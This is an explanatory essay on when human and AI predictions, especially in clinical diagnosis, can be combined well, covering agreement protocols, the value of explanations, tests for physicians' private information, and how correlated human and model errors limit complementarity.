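*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) offers a way to justify relying on a human-AI team without explaining each of its answers. It starts from computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable for the task, and treats the human and the AI together as one such process. A patient or regulator can then accept the team's prediction if the team works reliably, and a history of complementarity is evidence that it does.

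Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI is never wrong, no team can beat it, but a team that always follows it is perfectly reliable. A team whose members are right 52% and 54% of the time achieves complementarity if it is right 56% of the time, but nobody should trust that team with a diagnosis. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore also check how the team does on different groups of patients, whether it handles uncertainty properly, and whether someone monitors it after the AI changes.

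This suits a physician with a hunch, because a process can be reliable even if nobody can explain its parts. It also helps a hospital explain to a patient why it uses the model, but it's less help in explaining why that patient's diagnosis was wrong. As Ferrario and colleagues acknowledge, complementarity measures past performance and requires known outcomes, so a physician can't use it to decide which judgment to trust about the current patient.

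### What two bare numbers can lose

Good records can't always make up for missing reasons. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that is easy to turn into a medical one. A patient is ill if exactly one of two findings is present. Each finding is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. The physician sees only finding A, and the model's data include only finding B.

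| Finding A | Finding B | Patient | Physician's estimate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | well | 50% | 50% |
| present | absent | ill | 50% | 50% |
| absent | present | ill | 50% | 50% |
| absent | absent | well | 50% | 50% |

Each row covers a quarter of patients. Finding A alone doesn't help the physician, because half of the patients who have it are ill and so are half of those who don't. Finding B alone doesn't help the model for the same reason. Both sources are perfectly calibrated and always agree, but anyone who knew both findings could diagnose every patient correctly.

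No combination formula can recover the diagnosis. A formula gives the same answer whenever it receives the same two numbers, and here it always receives 50% and 50%. Averaging and the Bayesian formula both give 50%. A regression fitted to a million past patients would do no better, and routing fails too, because the two numbers don't contain the necessary information.

The team doesn't need a full explanation, though. If the physician reports whether finding A is present, someone who can see finding B knows the diagnosis. This kind of problem can arise whenever the meaning of one finding depends on another. For instance, a normal pulse is usually reassuring in someone who may be bleeding, but much less so if the patient takes a drug that keeps the pulse low.

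### Exchanging numbers until they agree

On the other side of the argument, Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) famously proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The two people don't have to reveal their evidence.

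Aumann illustrates this with a coin for which every possible bias is equally likely at first. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and gives the next toss a 67% chance of heads, while the other gets tails and gives it 33%. If each knows that the other made one toss, they can work out from the two numbers that there was one head and one tail, so both revise to 50%.

Combining their probabilities is harder if they don't know how many tosses the other made. Someone who gets three heads in four tosses will also give 67%, and someone who gets one head in four will also give 33%. Suppose the first person made one toss and got heads, while the second made four and got one head. Together they have two heads in five tosses, so the right probability is 43%, not 50%. 67% and 33% don't show how much evidence they are based on. Similarly, a physician's 60% could come from a glance at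 the patient or from an hour with them.

Further rounds can help. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people with the same prior, each with a finite number of possible observations, will always eventually agree if they take turns announcing and revising their probabilities. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows how to construct such exchanges, and one of its intermediate steps adapts well to a clinic with 80 patients. The physician gets one of three impressions of each patient, and the model receives one of three sets of data.

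| | Data X | Data Y | Data Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impression A | 9 ill, 3 well | none | 24 well |
| Impression B | none | 3 ill | 9 well |
| Impression C | 24 well | 8 ill | none |

Suppose a physician forms impression A of a patient, and the model has data X. Both have the table, but neither can see which row or column the other has.

1. The physician announces 25%, because 9 of the 36 patients in the top row are ill. This reveals nothing, since the other two rows also give 25%.
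2. The model announces 25%, because 9 of the 36 patients in the first column are ill. This reveals that it has data X, since data Y would give 100% and data Z would give 0%.
3. The physician now knows that the patient is one of the twelve in the top left cell, nine of whom are ill, and announces 75%.
4. The model also moves to 75%, since impression C with data X would have led the physician to announce 0%.

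The patient's probability of illness has tripled without either side giving a reason. Averaging the first two numbers would have given 25%, and so would the Bayesian formula, because the base rate is also 25%. A team that stopped as soon as its numbers matched would also have stopped at 25%. In the longest version of the example in *Rational Dialogues*, the two sides announce 25% four times between them before moving to 75%.

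Even a complete exchange can leave evidence unused. In the example with two findings, both sides would repeat 50% forever. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis point out that such cases are rare because they depend on an exact coincidence. If finding B were present in 51% of patients instead of 50%, the physician would announce 49% when finding A is present and 51% when it is absent. The announcement would reveal whether finding A is present, and the model could move straight to 0% or 100%.

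This exchange works in theory, but it depends on telling 49% from 51%, and gut estimates vary too much from one occasion to the next for a two-point difference to mean anything. It also requires both sides to start from the same prior, calculate correctly, and know what the other would have announced for every possible observation. A physician would need to know that the model would have announced 100% if it had seen data Y, which is hard to know when the model gives no reasons. As Aumann noted, people who respect each other still disagree, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias.

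### Agreement protocols that assume less

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these demands with a condition that a clinic can check. The model and the physician take turns giving probabilities, starting with the model, until the two numbers are close. They learn the true outcome before the next patient. Neither needs a prior or has to reason perfectly, but both must have conversation calibration, meaning that each side's probabilities are right on average for every combination of its own current number and the other side's last one.

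Suppose the model gives 70% to 100 patients, and the physician replies with 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half. The physician has conversation calibration if 45 of the first 50 patients and 25 of the second 50 are ill. The model's 70% then has a Brier score of 0.21, and the physician's replies have a score of 0.17. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point disagreement (0.2²).

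The conversation also has to end, because every disagreement between calibrated sides lowers the squared error by the square of the gap, and the error can't fall below zero. If the two sides want to be within *ε* of each other for all but a share *δ* of patients, they need at most 1 ÷ (*ε*²*δ*) rounds. Getting within 10 percentage points for 90% of patients therefore takes at most 1 ÷ (0.1² × 0.1), or 1,000 rounds. The conversation may be shorter than this worst case, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will be short enough for a clinic.

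Collina and colleagues show how to convert any existing model into one that meets its half of the condition, at least approximately. They have to assume that the human meets the other half. The radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice would probably fail it, since their revised probabilities were often wrong in a direction that could be predicted from the model's number.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two sides have pooled their evidence. *Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, gives a condition under which the exchange does as well as the best predictor, of a chosen type, with access to both sides' data. Whenever such a predictor can beat a constant guess, at least one side must be able to beat that guess with its own data, if only slightly. The two findings violate this condition because neither helps without the other. The condition is easier to meet when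 each source is somewhat informative alone, as the physician and the model seem to be.

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about aiming for agreement. They construct cases in which both sides immediately agree on the best action but get very little of the possible benefit. Agreement can also be temporary, as with the first two 25% announcements in the clinic with 80 patients, and waiting for lasting agreement can take longer than sending all the evidence.

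Their alternative is for each side to send a short message about which broad group its evidence falls into. A computer works out the groups in advance so that the messages are useful for the decision. This is a compromise between a bare number and a full explanation. A physician might tick a box to show that the patient looks pale, even if they can't say how much the pallor contributed to the 60%. But this method won't help with a hunch that doesn't fit any of the boxes.

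If the two sides exchange only their conclusions, probabilities can be much better than verdicts. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, describe a task in which two agents hold alternate pieces of a chain of evidence. In one case, the first agent's evidence supports "yes" with 70% probability. The second agent hears this and uses its own evidence to lower the probability to 55%. The first agent's next piece of evidence lowers it to 45%, so the best answer is "no". If they exchange only verdicts, the first agent answers "yes", the second agrees, and the first never learns that the probability has fallen to 55%. With these strengths of evidence, the agents settle on the wrong verdict a quarter of the time.

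Shi and colleagues also tested language models that each saw part of a maze and had to choose moves together. The models' stated probabilities were often no more useful to their partners than the chosen moves alone. Correcting those probabilities using past outcomes improved the results for every model tested. Exchanging probabilities can therefore partly replace exchanging reasons, but only if someone has checked the probabilities against past outcomes.

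### Whether explanations improve decisions

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, human-AI teams did about as badly compared with their better member working alone whether or not the model's output came with an explanation. One set of experiments helps show why.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI alone was more accurate than people and the AI together. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often will then help, even if it doesn't help them spot its mistakes. They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

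People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, the teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

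On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the highlights raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

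People can also like explanations that don't make them more accurate. When one of the researchers chose the phrases to highlight in the beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that asks physicians whether they want explanations will probably hear that they do, but it should also measure whether explanations make their diagnoses more accurate.

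### True accounts, plausible stories and checkable evidence

An "explanation" can be a true account of how the model reached its answer. It can also be a plausible story that makes the answer sound right, whether or not the model reached it that way. Or it can be evidence that lets the user check whether the answer is right.

For the reviews, the computer-generated highlights came from LIME, a method that estimates which words most influenced the model's prediction. The highlights are therefore an attempt to explain the prediction accurately. An accurate explanation of a diagnosis could show that the model and the physician both relied on the anaemia, but the reasoning it describes could still be bad. Kempt and Nagel add that physicians have to use their own assumptions to interpret such output, so they may read reasons into it that aren't there.

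For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote the explanations with the help of a test preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researcher made up an equally polished argument for each wrong one. The explanations were plausible but had no connection to the model's calculations. A language model that outputs 70% can similarly produce a convincing paragraph about weight loss and fatigue, but the paragraph alone doesn't show that either symptom affected the 70%.

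*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only when they let people verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks don't allow this. This theory fits the fact-checking experiment with Gemini's answers, where seeing the quotations the model had found helped raters more than seeing its verdict. People can use a quotation to settle whether a sentence is true, but they can rarely tell from a highlighted word whether a review is positive overall.

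Diagnosis falls between these. If the model's output lists a low haemoglobin reading, the physician can check that the reading is correct and belongs to this patient, but not that it justifies 70% instead of 50%. Knowing the input is still enough to catch a laboratory mix-up or avoid counting the anaemia twice, so a hospital should ask for the model's most important inputs even if nobody can explain how it weighs them.

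People can combine evidence badly even when they have all of it. In the urn experiment in Chennai, people gave much less weight to a partner's draws than to their own, although they knew exactly what the partner had drawn.

The GPs in the Spanish study felt alarmed by more than half of the patients who turned out to have a serious disease. If a clinic acted only on alarms that the GP could explain, it would lose the warning for some of those patients. GPs would also have an incentive to find a plausible reason for every hunch, and colleagues could mistake that reason for evidence.

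## Does the human know something the model does not?

A GP's unexplained alarm is worth acting on only if it adds something to what the model already has. Likewise, our physician's 60% deserves no weight if the model has already made full use of everything that estimate is based on.

### Real and imagined broken legs

Meehl's exception for rare, decisive facts comes from a story about a professor. A formula uses the professor's age, academic field and personality to predict a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would lower the estimate.

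The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Its designers would need records of many professors with broken legs to learn the effect from data, and the same for every other unusual problem that keeps people at home. A person doesn't need these records because they already know that someone with a broken leg is likely to stay home.

People also see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula's yes-or-no answers are right 90% of the time. An expert who overrules it gains one correct answer if the broken leg is real, but loses 0.8 correct answers on average if it is imagined (0.9 lost and 0.1 gained). To break even, the expert needs at least 44% of these exceptions to be real.

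People easily imagine exceptions. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that sales forecasters tend to have a ready explanation for every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones. Fildes and Goodwin also repeat Nassim Taleb's story about the day in 2003 when US Treasury prices rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein, then fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements.

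In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, described in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), people kept adjusting a statistical forecast even though a display showed that their adjustments made it worse and cost them money.

Nobody can check a hunch the way a colleague can check whether a leg is broken, so the clinic has to find out from past cases whether similar hunches have added anything to the model's predictions.

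### Comparing patients who look the same to the model

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that doesn't require the expert to explain anything. If two patients have identical inputs, the model has to give them the same number. A physician who can still tell which of the two is ill must be using something else. The test has four steps:

1. Pair patients whose inputs to the model are identical, or as close as possible.
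2. Count the physician's errors over all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the physician's two judgments. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the swapped judgments do as well as the real ones.

If the physician has used only the model's inputs, chance determines which of two patients with identical inputs got which judgment, and swapping the two judgments should not change the number of errors on average. If swapping usually adds errors, the physician probably has information that the model lacks.

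Here are six pairs from a made-up clinic. A worried physician counts as predicting illness.

| Pair | Model's number for both | First patient | Second patient | Physician's errors | Errors after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | worried, ill | not worried, well | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 40% | worried, ill | not worried, well | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 20% | worried, ill | not worried, well | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 70% | worried, well | not worried, ill | 2 | 0 |
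| 5 | 70% | worried, ill | worried, well | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 20% | worried, well | not worried, well | 1 | 1 |

The physician made four errors, and random swapping produces six on average. Swapping changes the number of errors only in the first four pairs, because in the other two the physician judged both patients alike or both had the same outcome. Of the 16 equally likely ways to swap those four pairs or leave them, one gives fewer errors than the physician made and four give the same number. Counting each tie as half, the swapped judgments do better than the physician's three times in 16, or 19% of the time. The physician may have private information, but six pairs are too few to tell.

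### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

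Judged by accuracy alone, the physicians did badly. They admitted 86% of the patients, of whom fewer than half had a bad outcome, and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and admitting everyone above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. (The physicians were clearly trying not to miss anyone. They sent home only about 1% of the patients who had a bad outcome, and the cut-off of 7 would have sent home 27%.)

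The matched pairs gave a different impression. Every pair in this table had identical values for all nine inputs as the score records them.

| Pairs compared | Swaps that would add errors | Swaps that would remove errors | How often swapped decisions did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 6% |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | under 0.1% |

In 44 of the 1,000 pairs, the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. That's very strong evidence that they knew something the nine inputs didn't include, even though a simple cut-off was more accurate overall.

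The physicians' advantage over the score isn't evidence of a gut feeling, because they may have used facts that the score omits. For example, the score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask. If such facts explain the advantage, the hospital could add them to the score, and the advantage might disappear.

The decisions to admit patients may also have affected the outcomes. A patient already in hospital can more easily get an urgent procedure, which would make the decision to admit look right. Different specialists decided on the procedures, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome.

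A clinic can run a simpler version without knowing the model's inputs, by pairing patients who get the same number from the model. This shows whether the physician adds anything to that particular model, which is all the clinic needs to know. The clinic may need several hundred pairs, since 100 weren't quite enough here.

### Using the human only where it helps

A clinic that knows its physicians have private information still has to find out which patients it concerns. The training data on bleeding patients contained 669 different combinations of inputs, most shared by only a handful of patients. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore use larger groups. They choose a family of models that a hospital could realistically build, then divide the patients so that within each group, no model's predictions are more than weakly related to the outcome.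 They then fit a regression in each group to predict the outcome from the human's judgment, which gets zero weight if it is uninformative there.

Suppose a group has 100 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and no model can tell the patients apart. Predicting 50% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25. The physician is worried about 50 patients, 35 of whom are ill, and not worried about the other 50, 15 of whom are ill. Predicting 70% for the first 50 and 30% for the rest lowers the score to 0.21.

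The paper proves more generally that the squared error falls by at least four times the square of the covariance between judgment and outcome, with a small allowance for imperfect grouping. In the example, 35% of patients are ill and also worry the physician, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The covariance is the difference, 0.10, and 4 × 0.10² is 0.04, which is exactly the improvement in the score.

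The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Neither side was clearly better overall. But for 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung. The published rates imply that 106 of them had one and 42 didn't.

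The radiologists could partly tell which of these patients had a collapsed lung. Of the patients the first radiologist said had one, 79% did, compared with 49% of the others. A formula could use that difference, but simply following the radiologists would hardly have helped, because the algorithms were right about 106 of the 148 patients and the three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107. Following the radiologists would mainly suit a hospital that worries more about false alarms than about missed cases.

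The radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had, so they had no extra evidence. They read the same image differently, and a better model might learn to read it as they did.

In another of the paper's tests, people's judgments were closer to hunches. They looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. The most accurate group of people was right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for a model that used features such as the size of the team and the ages of its members. Even so, people's guesses predicted success within every group of teams that simple models couldn't distinguish.

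For the bleeding patients, the method improved predictions less than the matched pairs had suggested it would. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted these patients into seven groups. Adding the physicians' decisions reduced the squared error on 724 new patients from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians can have information the model lacks about a few patients without changing the average error much.

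The paper also considers a policy that leaves the decision to physicians in only one of the seven groups and automates the other 86% of decisions. This policy would have admitted 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome. It would also have admitted 54% of the patients without one, compared with 77% under the physicians alone. But under clinical guidelines, an automated rule should catch at least 99% of serious cases. The policy also looks little better than admitting everyone with a score above 2, which admitted 97% of patients with a bad outcome and 57% of the others in the full set of patients.

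### Hunches about sick children

Doctors in Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues' *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012) made two judgments about each of 3,890 children in Belgian primary care. The first, a clinical impression, was whether the illness seemed serious from the child's history and examination. The second was whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. They recorded both before seeing further test results.

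The doctors' clinical impression of 3,369 children was reassuring, but six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong about two of the six and about 44 of the others. A gut feeling therefore had a likelihood ratio of 25.5, far higher than the 2.8 for the Spanish GPs' alarms, and raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to 4%. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend responding to it with a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for. They don't suggest sending every such child to hospital.

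This resembles the matching test because it tests whether the hunch separates children who had all received the same assessment. But "not serious" is a very coarse assessment, and a model that used each child's breathing rate and alertness might have caught the same two children. Two is also a very small number. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from 7.9 to 82, and if the doctors had missed one of the two children, the ratio would have been about 13. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra tests may have uncovered infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

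Doctors were much more likely to have a hunch if the parents said that this illness was unlike any the child had had before. Convulsions, drowsiness, unusual breathing and weight loss also made a hunch more likely. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in hunches, so the rest came from something unrecorded or from noise. A parent's worry is a good candidate for private information because a model that uses only vital signs will never receive it, though it is easy to write down.

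A larger English study found less value in such feelings. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* covers 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling didn't predict which children would come back. The treatment may have prevented some return visits, or the hunch may have added no useful information beyond the symptoms.

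### Predicting who will survive

SUPPORT, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, compared physicians' numerical estimates of survival with those of a statistical model. Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (*The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, 1995) used data from 4,301 patients at five hospitals to build a model that predicted survival over the next 180 days. Its inputs included diagnosis, age, neurological condition and eleven physiological measurements. They tested it on 4,028 new patients, whose physicians gave their estimates on the third day of the study.

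The model had an AUROC of 0.78, and the physicians discriminated equally well. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.82. The physicians must have had information that wasn't in the model's output, and the researchers didn't need to know what it was.

Part of that information may have been the physicians' own intentions. A physician who expects a patient to die may recommend comfort care instead of intensive treatment, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. The model is also three decades old and used few inputs, so physicians would probably add less to a modern model that reads the full record.

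### Reading nurses' worry from their charting

A hospital can infer a hunch from what staff do instead of asking for it. A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more comments. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely look at this documentation. The CONCERN system turns the pattern into a risk score. It uses how often and when nurses assess a patient, and updates the score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

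A randomised trial of CONCERN, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, assigned groups of patients either to care teams that saw the score or to teams that didn't. Liu, writing for the medical site JournalFeed, reports that the trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and that the risk of death in hospital at any given time was 35.6% lower when care teams saw the score. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, adds that stays were more than half a day shorter on average and that the risk of sepsis fell by 7.5%.

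These outcomes are much more important than a small rise in AUROC. But the trial compared care with the score to care without it, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' intuition. Nurses also check patients more often when their vital signs are abnormal, and an ordinary warning system would detect those abnormal signs too. To isolate the intuition, researchers would have to compare patients with the same vital signs but different charting patterns.

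Once the score includes a nurse's worry, that worry is no longer private information, so a nurse who sees a high score shouldn't count the worry again.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

Companies have tested human exceptions to a model's predictions on a larger scale than hospitals can. Software predicts next month's sales of each product, and planners adjust the prediction if they know about something the software doesn't account for, such as a promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to help, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

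For the three manufacturers, the 2006 working paper divides the adjustments in each direction into a smaller half and a larger half.

| Adjustment | Right direction, smaller half | Right direction, larger half | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Some upward adjustments were very bad, which the medians don't show. The average error on products adjusted upward rose from 29% to 40%, while the average error on those adjusted downward fell from 47% to 27%. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, since planners and their colleagues in marketing want a promotion to succeed.

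They think large adjustments do better because a planner who doubles a forecast will have to justify it, and so probably has a good reason. Small adjustments are often tinkering, or a cautious response to unreliable information. A physician who moves the model's 70% to 72% may be tinkering too. But this doesn't show that a large change based on a hunch is reliable, because the planners often made large changes in response to a known event.

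At the fourth company, a retailer, upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. Its planners looked worse at this than they were, because they were often estimating how much stock would cover nearly all likely demand, not how much they expected to sell. Similarly, if a physician said 60% but meant "don't send this patient home", the clinic would wrongly conclude that the physician was overconfident.

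Later evidence is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined six data sets with about 147,000 forecasts. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Planners have access to information the algorithm lacks, but the evidence that they used it well was weak, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

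### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman was known for studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying experts such as firefighters who use it well. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The person doesn't have to be able to name the cues. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can feel very confident in an intuition even when neither condition holds.

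Hospital nurses probably come closest to having both informative cues and feedback on their judgments. They watch the same patients for hours, and a patient who is getting worse often shows it within a shift. Emergency physicians also see plenty of informative cues, but they may never hear what happened to a patient after admission or discharge.

Primary care doctors have less chance to learn about serious infections in children. Only 21 of the 3,890 Belgian children had one, so a doctor who sees a thousand sick children would see about five cases. This may be why experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their junior colleagues'. But Dutch GPs' hunches about cancer did improve with experience, which is hard to explain this way because a cancer diagnosis can take months.

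Planners see sales results every month, but much of the variation in sales is random and promotions differ from one another. None of the four companies recorded the reasons for adjustments effectively, so planners had little chance to learn which reasons were good.

The physicians in SUPPORT are harder to classify, because their estimates improved on the model's even though their patients' outcomes took up to six months, far too long for quick feedback. They may have known useful facts that require no special intuition, such as a family's wishes about treatment. Kahneman and Klein's conditions describe when someone has learned to read cues well, so a person who has simply been told about a broken leg doesn't need to meet them.

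When people know the work well, their confidence may be a useful guide to their accuracy. The American Hospital Association's *Study looks at ability of physicians, nurses to predict outcomes* describes predictions for 303 intensive-care patients. Both physicians and nurses were more accurate when they were confident. A clinic can check whether this is true of its own staff before giving their confident hunches more weight.

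If a cue predicts illness reliably enough for a physician to learn it, a model that receives the same cue can usually learn it too, from far more patients. A physician's lasting advantage is therefore likely to come from cues that nobody records, such as how a patient sat or what a parent said at the door.

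## Do the two make different mistakes?

A physician can help the team without any information the model lacks, provided they are sometimes right when the model is wrong. The radiologists looking for collapsed lungs had only the images the algorithms had, but when every algorithm flagged a collapsed lung, they could still partly tell which alarms were false. If a physician and a model always fail on the same patients, though, neither can correct the other, however accurate they are.

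Suppose each of them diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. The possible benefit from using both depends on how much their errors overlap.

| Both wrong | Only the physician right | Only the model right | Correlation of errors | Oracle ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 12 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 96% |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | −0.25 | 100% |

If the errors are independent, both sources will be wrong on four patients in a hundred (20% of 20%). Separate audits would show 80% accuracy in every row, so the clinic needs to record both sources' results for each patient to find out which row matches its own case.

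Some shared mistakes are hard to avoid. An early illness may show few signs, so the physician and the model will tend to miss the same patients even if neither has influenced the other. A model that learns from physicians' past diagnoses can also learn their mistakes.

For numerical estimates, a clinic can calculate the best weights if it knows how strongly the errors are correlated, as in the hospital-stay example. A clinic with a new model usually doesn't know this.

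### Using a model of unknown quality

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what even a perfectly rational person can do in that position. Anyone can easily collect hundreds of a model's predictions and compare them with their own, but finding out the truth may take months or an expensive experiment. Byun and Wilder therefore assume that the person knows how their own predictions relate to the truth and to the model's predictions, but has only a lower limit on how well the model's predictions follow the truth. The person wants a rule that uses the model and is sure to beat ignoring it on average, for any model quality above that limit.

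Whether such a rule exists depends on covariance, the average product of two quantities' distances from their own means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together. An error here is the part of a prediction that doesn't follow the truth. Byun and Wilder prove that giving the model's prediction some positive weight is guaranteed to help exactly when

highest possible covariance of the two errors < lowest possible covariance of the model's predictions with the truth × share of the variance in the human's predictions that is error.

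Suppose a physician predicts how much longer or shorter than usual each patient will stay in hospital. The true differences have a variance of 2, and the physician's predictions have a variance of 1. Each prediction is right on average, so patients expected to stay two extra days do stay two extra days on average. The covariance between the predictions and the truth therefore equals the variance of the predictions, which is 1. The truth then accounts for 1² ÷ 2 = 0.5 of the variance in the predictions, and the other half is error.

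The physician will assume only that the model's predictions have a covariance of at least 0.3 with the truth, so the errors must have a covariance below 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Uncorrelated or negatively correlated errors always meet this condition, and any positive lower limit on the model's quality is then enough. If the errors are positively correlated, the physician can rely on the model only if it is better or the physician is worse.

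The largest improvement that the physician can guarantee is the square of the distance to the limit, divided by the variance of the model's predictions. If that variance is 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the average squared error falls by at least 0.15² = 0.0225. The physician's own squared error is 1, so this is an improvement of about 2%. With an error covariance of 0.10, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.25%. (The actual improvement will be larger if the model is better than the physician assumed.)

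In this example, the condition holds when the model's predictions have a higher covariance with the truth than with the physician's predictions. Suppose their covariance with the physician's predictions is 0.35. If their covariance with the truth is 0.5, the physician should adjust toward the model's prediction. If it is only 0.3, the model mostly repeats the physician's errors, and the physician should adjust away from its prediction. The physician could benefit in either case, but can't safely adjust without knowing which one applies.

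Byun and Wilder find a similar condition for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pursue an experiment. A guarantee is a strict standard, so a clinic that accepts good odds instead can use the model more freely. Once it has enough outcomes, it can replace the guesswork with measured weights.

### Errors in forecasts and social science

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors of people and of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in two sets of real predictions. It was positive in both, which is the difficult case for combining human and model predictions. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on 43 social science survey experiments, where people and models had predicted the size of each effect.

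The figure of 0.963 may exaggerate how similarly people and models think. For events with a yes-or-no outcome, much of every forecaster's error comes from the outcome itself. Two forecasters who say 50% every time will make identical errors even if they reason in different ways.

The researchers also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. Some prompts told the model to predict and correct human errors, while others told it to take a contrarian view or to rely on different information. Of the twelve combinations of prompt and task, only the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments made the correlation negative, moving it from 0.216 to −0.338.

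| Survey experiments | Ordinary prompt | Contrarian prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.216 | −0.338 |
| Model's squared error | 0.0285 | 0.0351 |
| Recalibrated human's squared error | 0.00524 | 0.00524 |
| Combined squared error | 0.00510 | 0.00490 |

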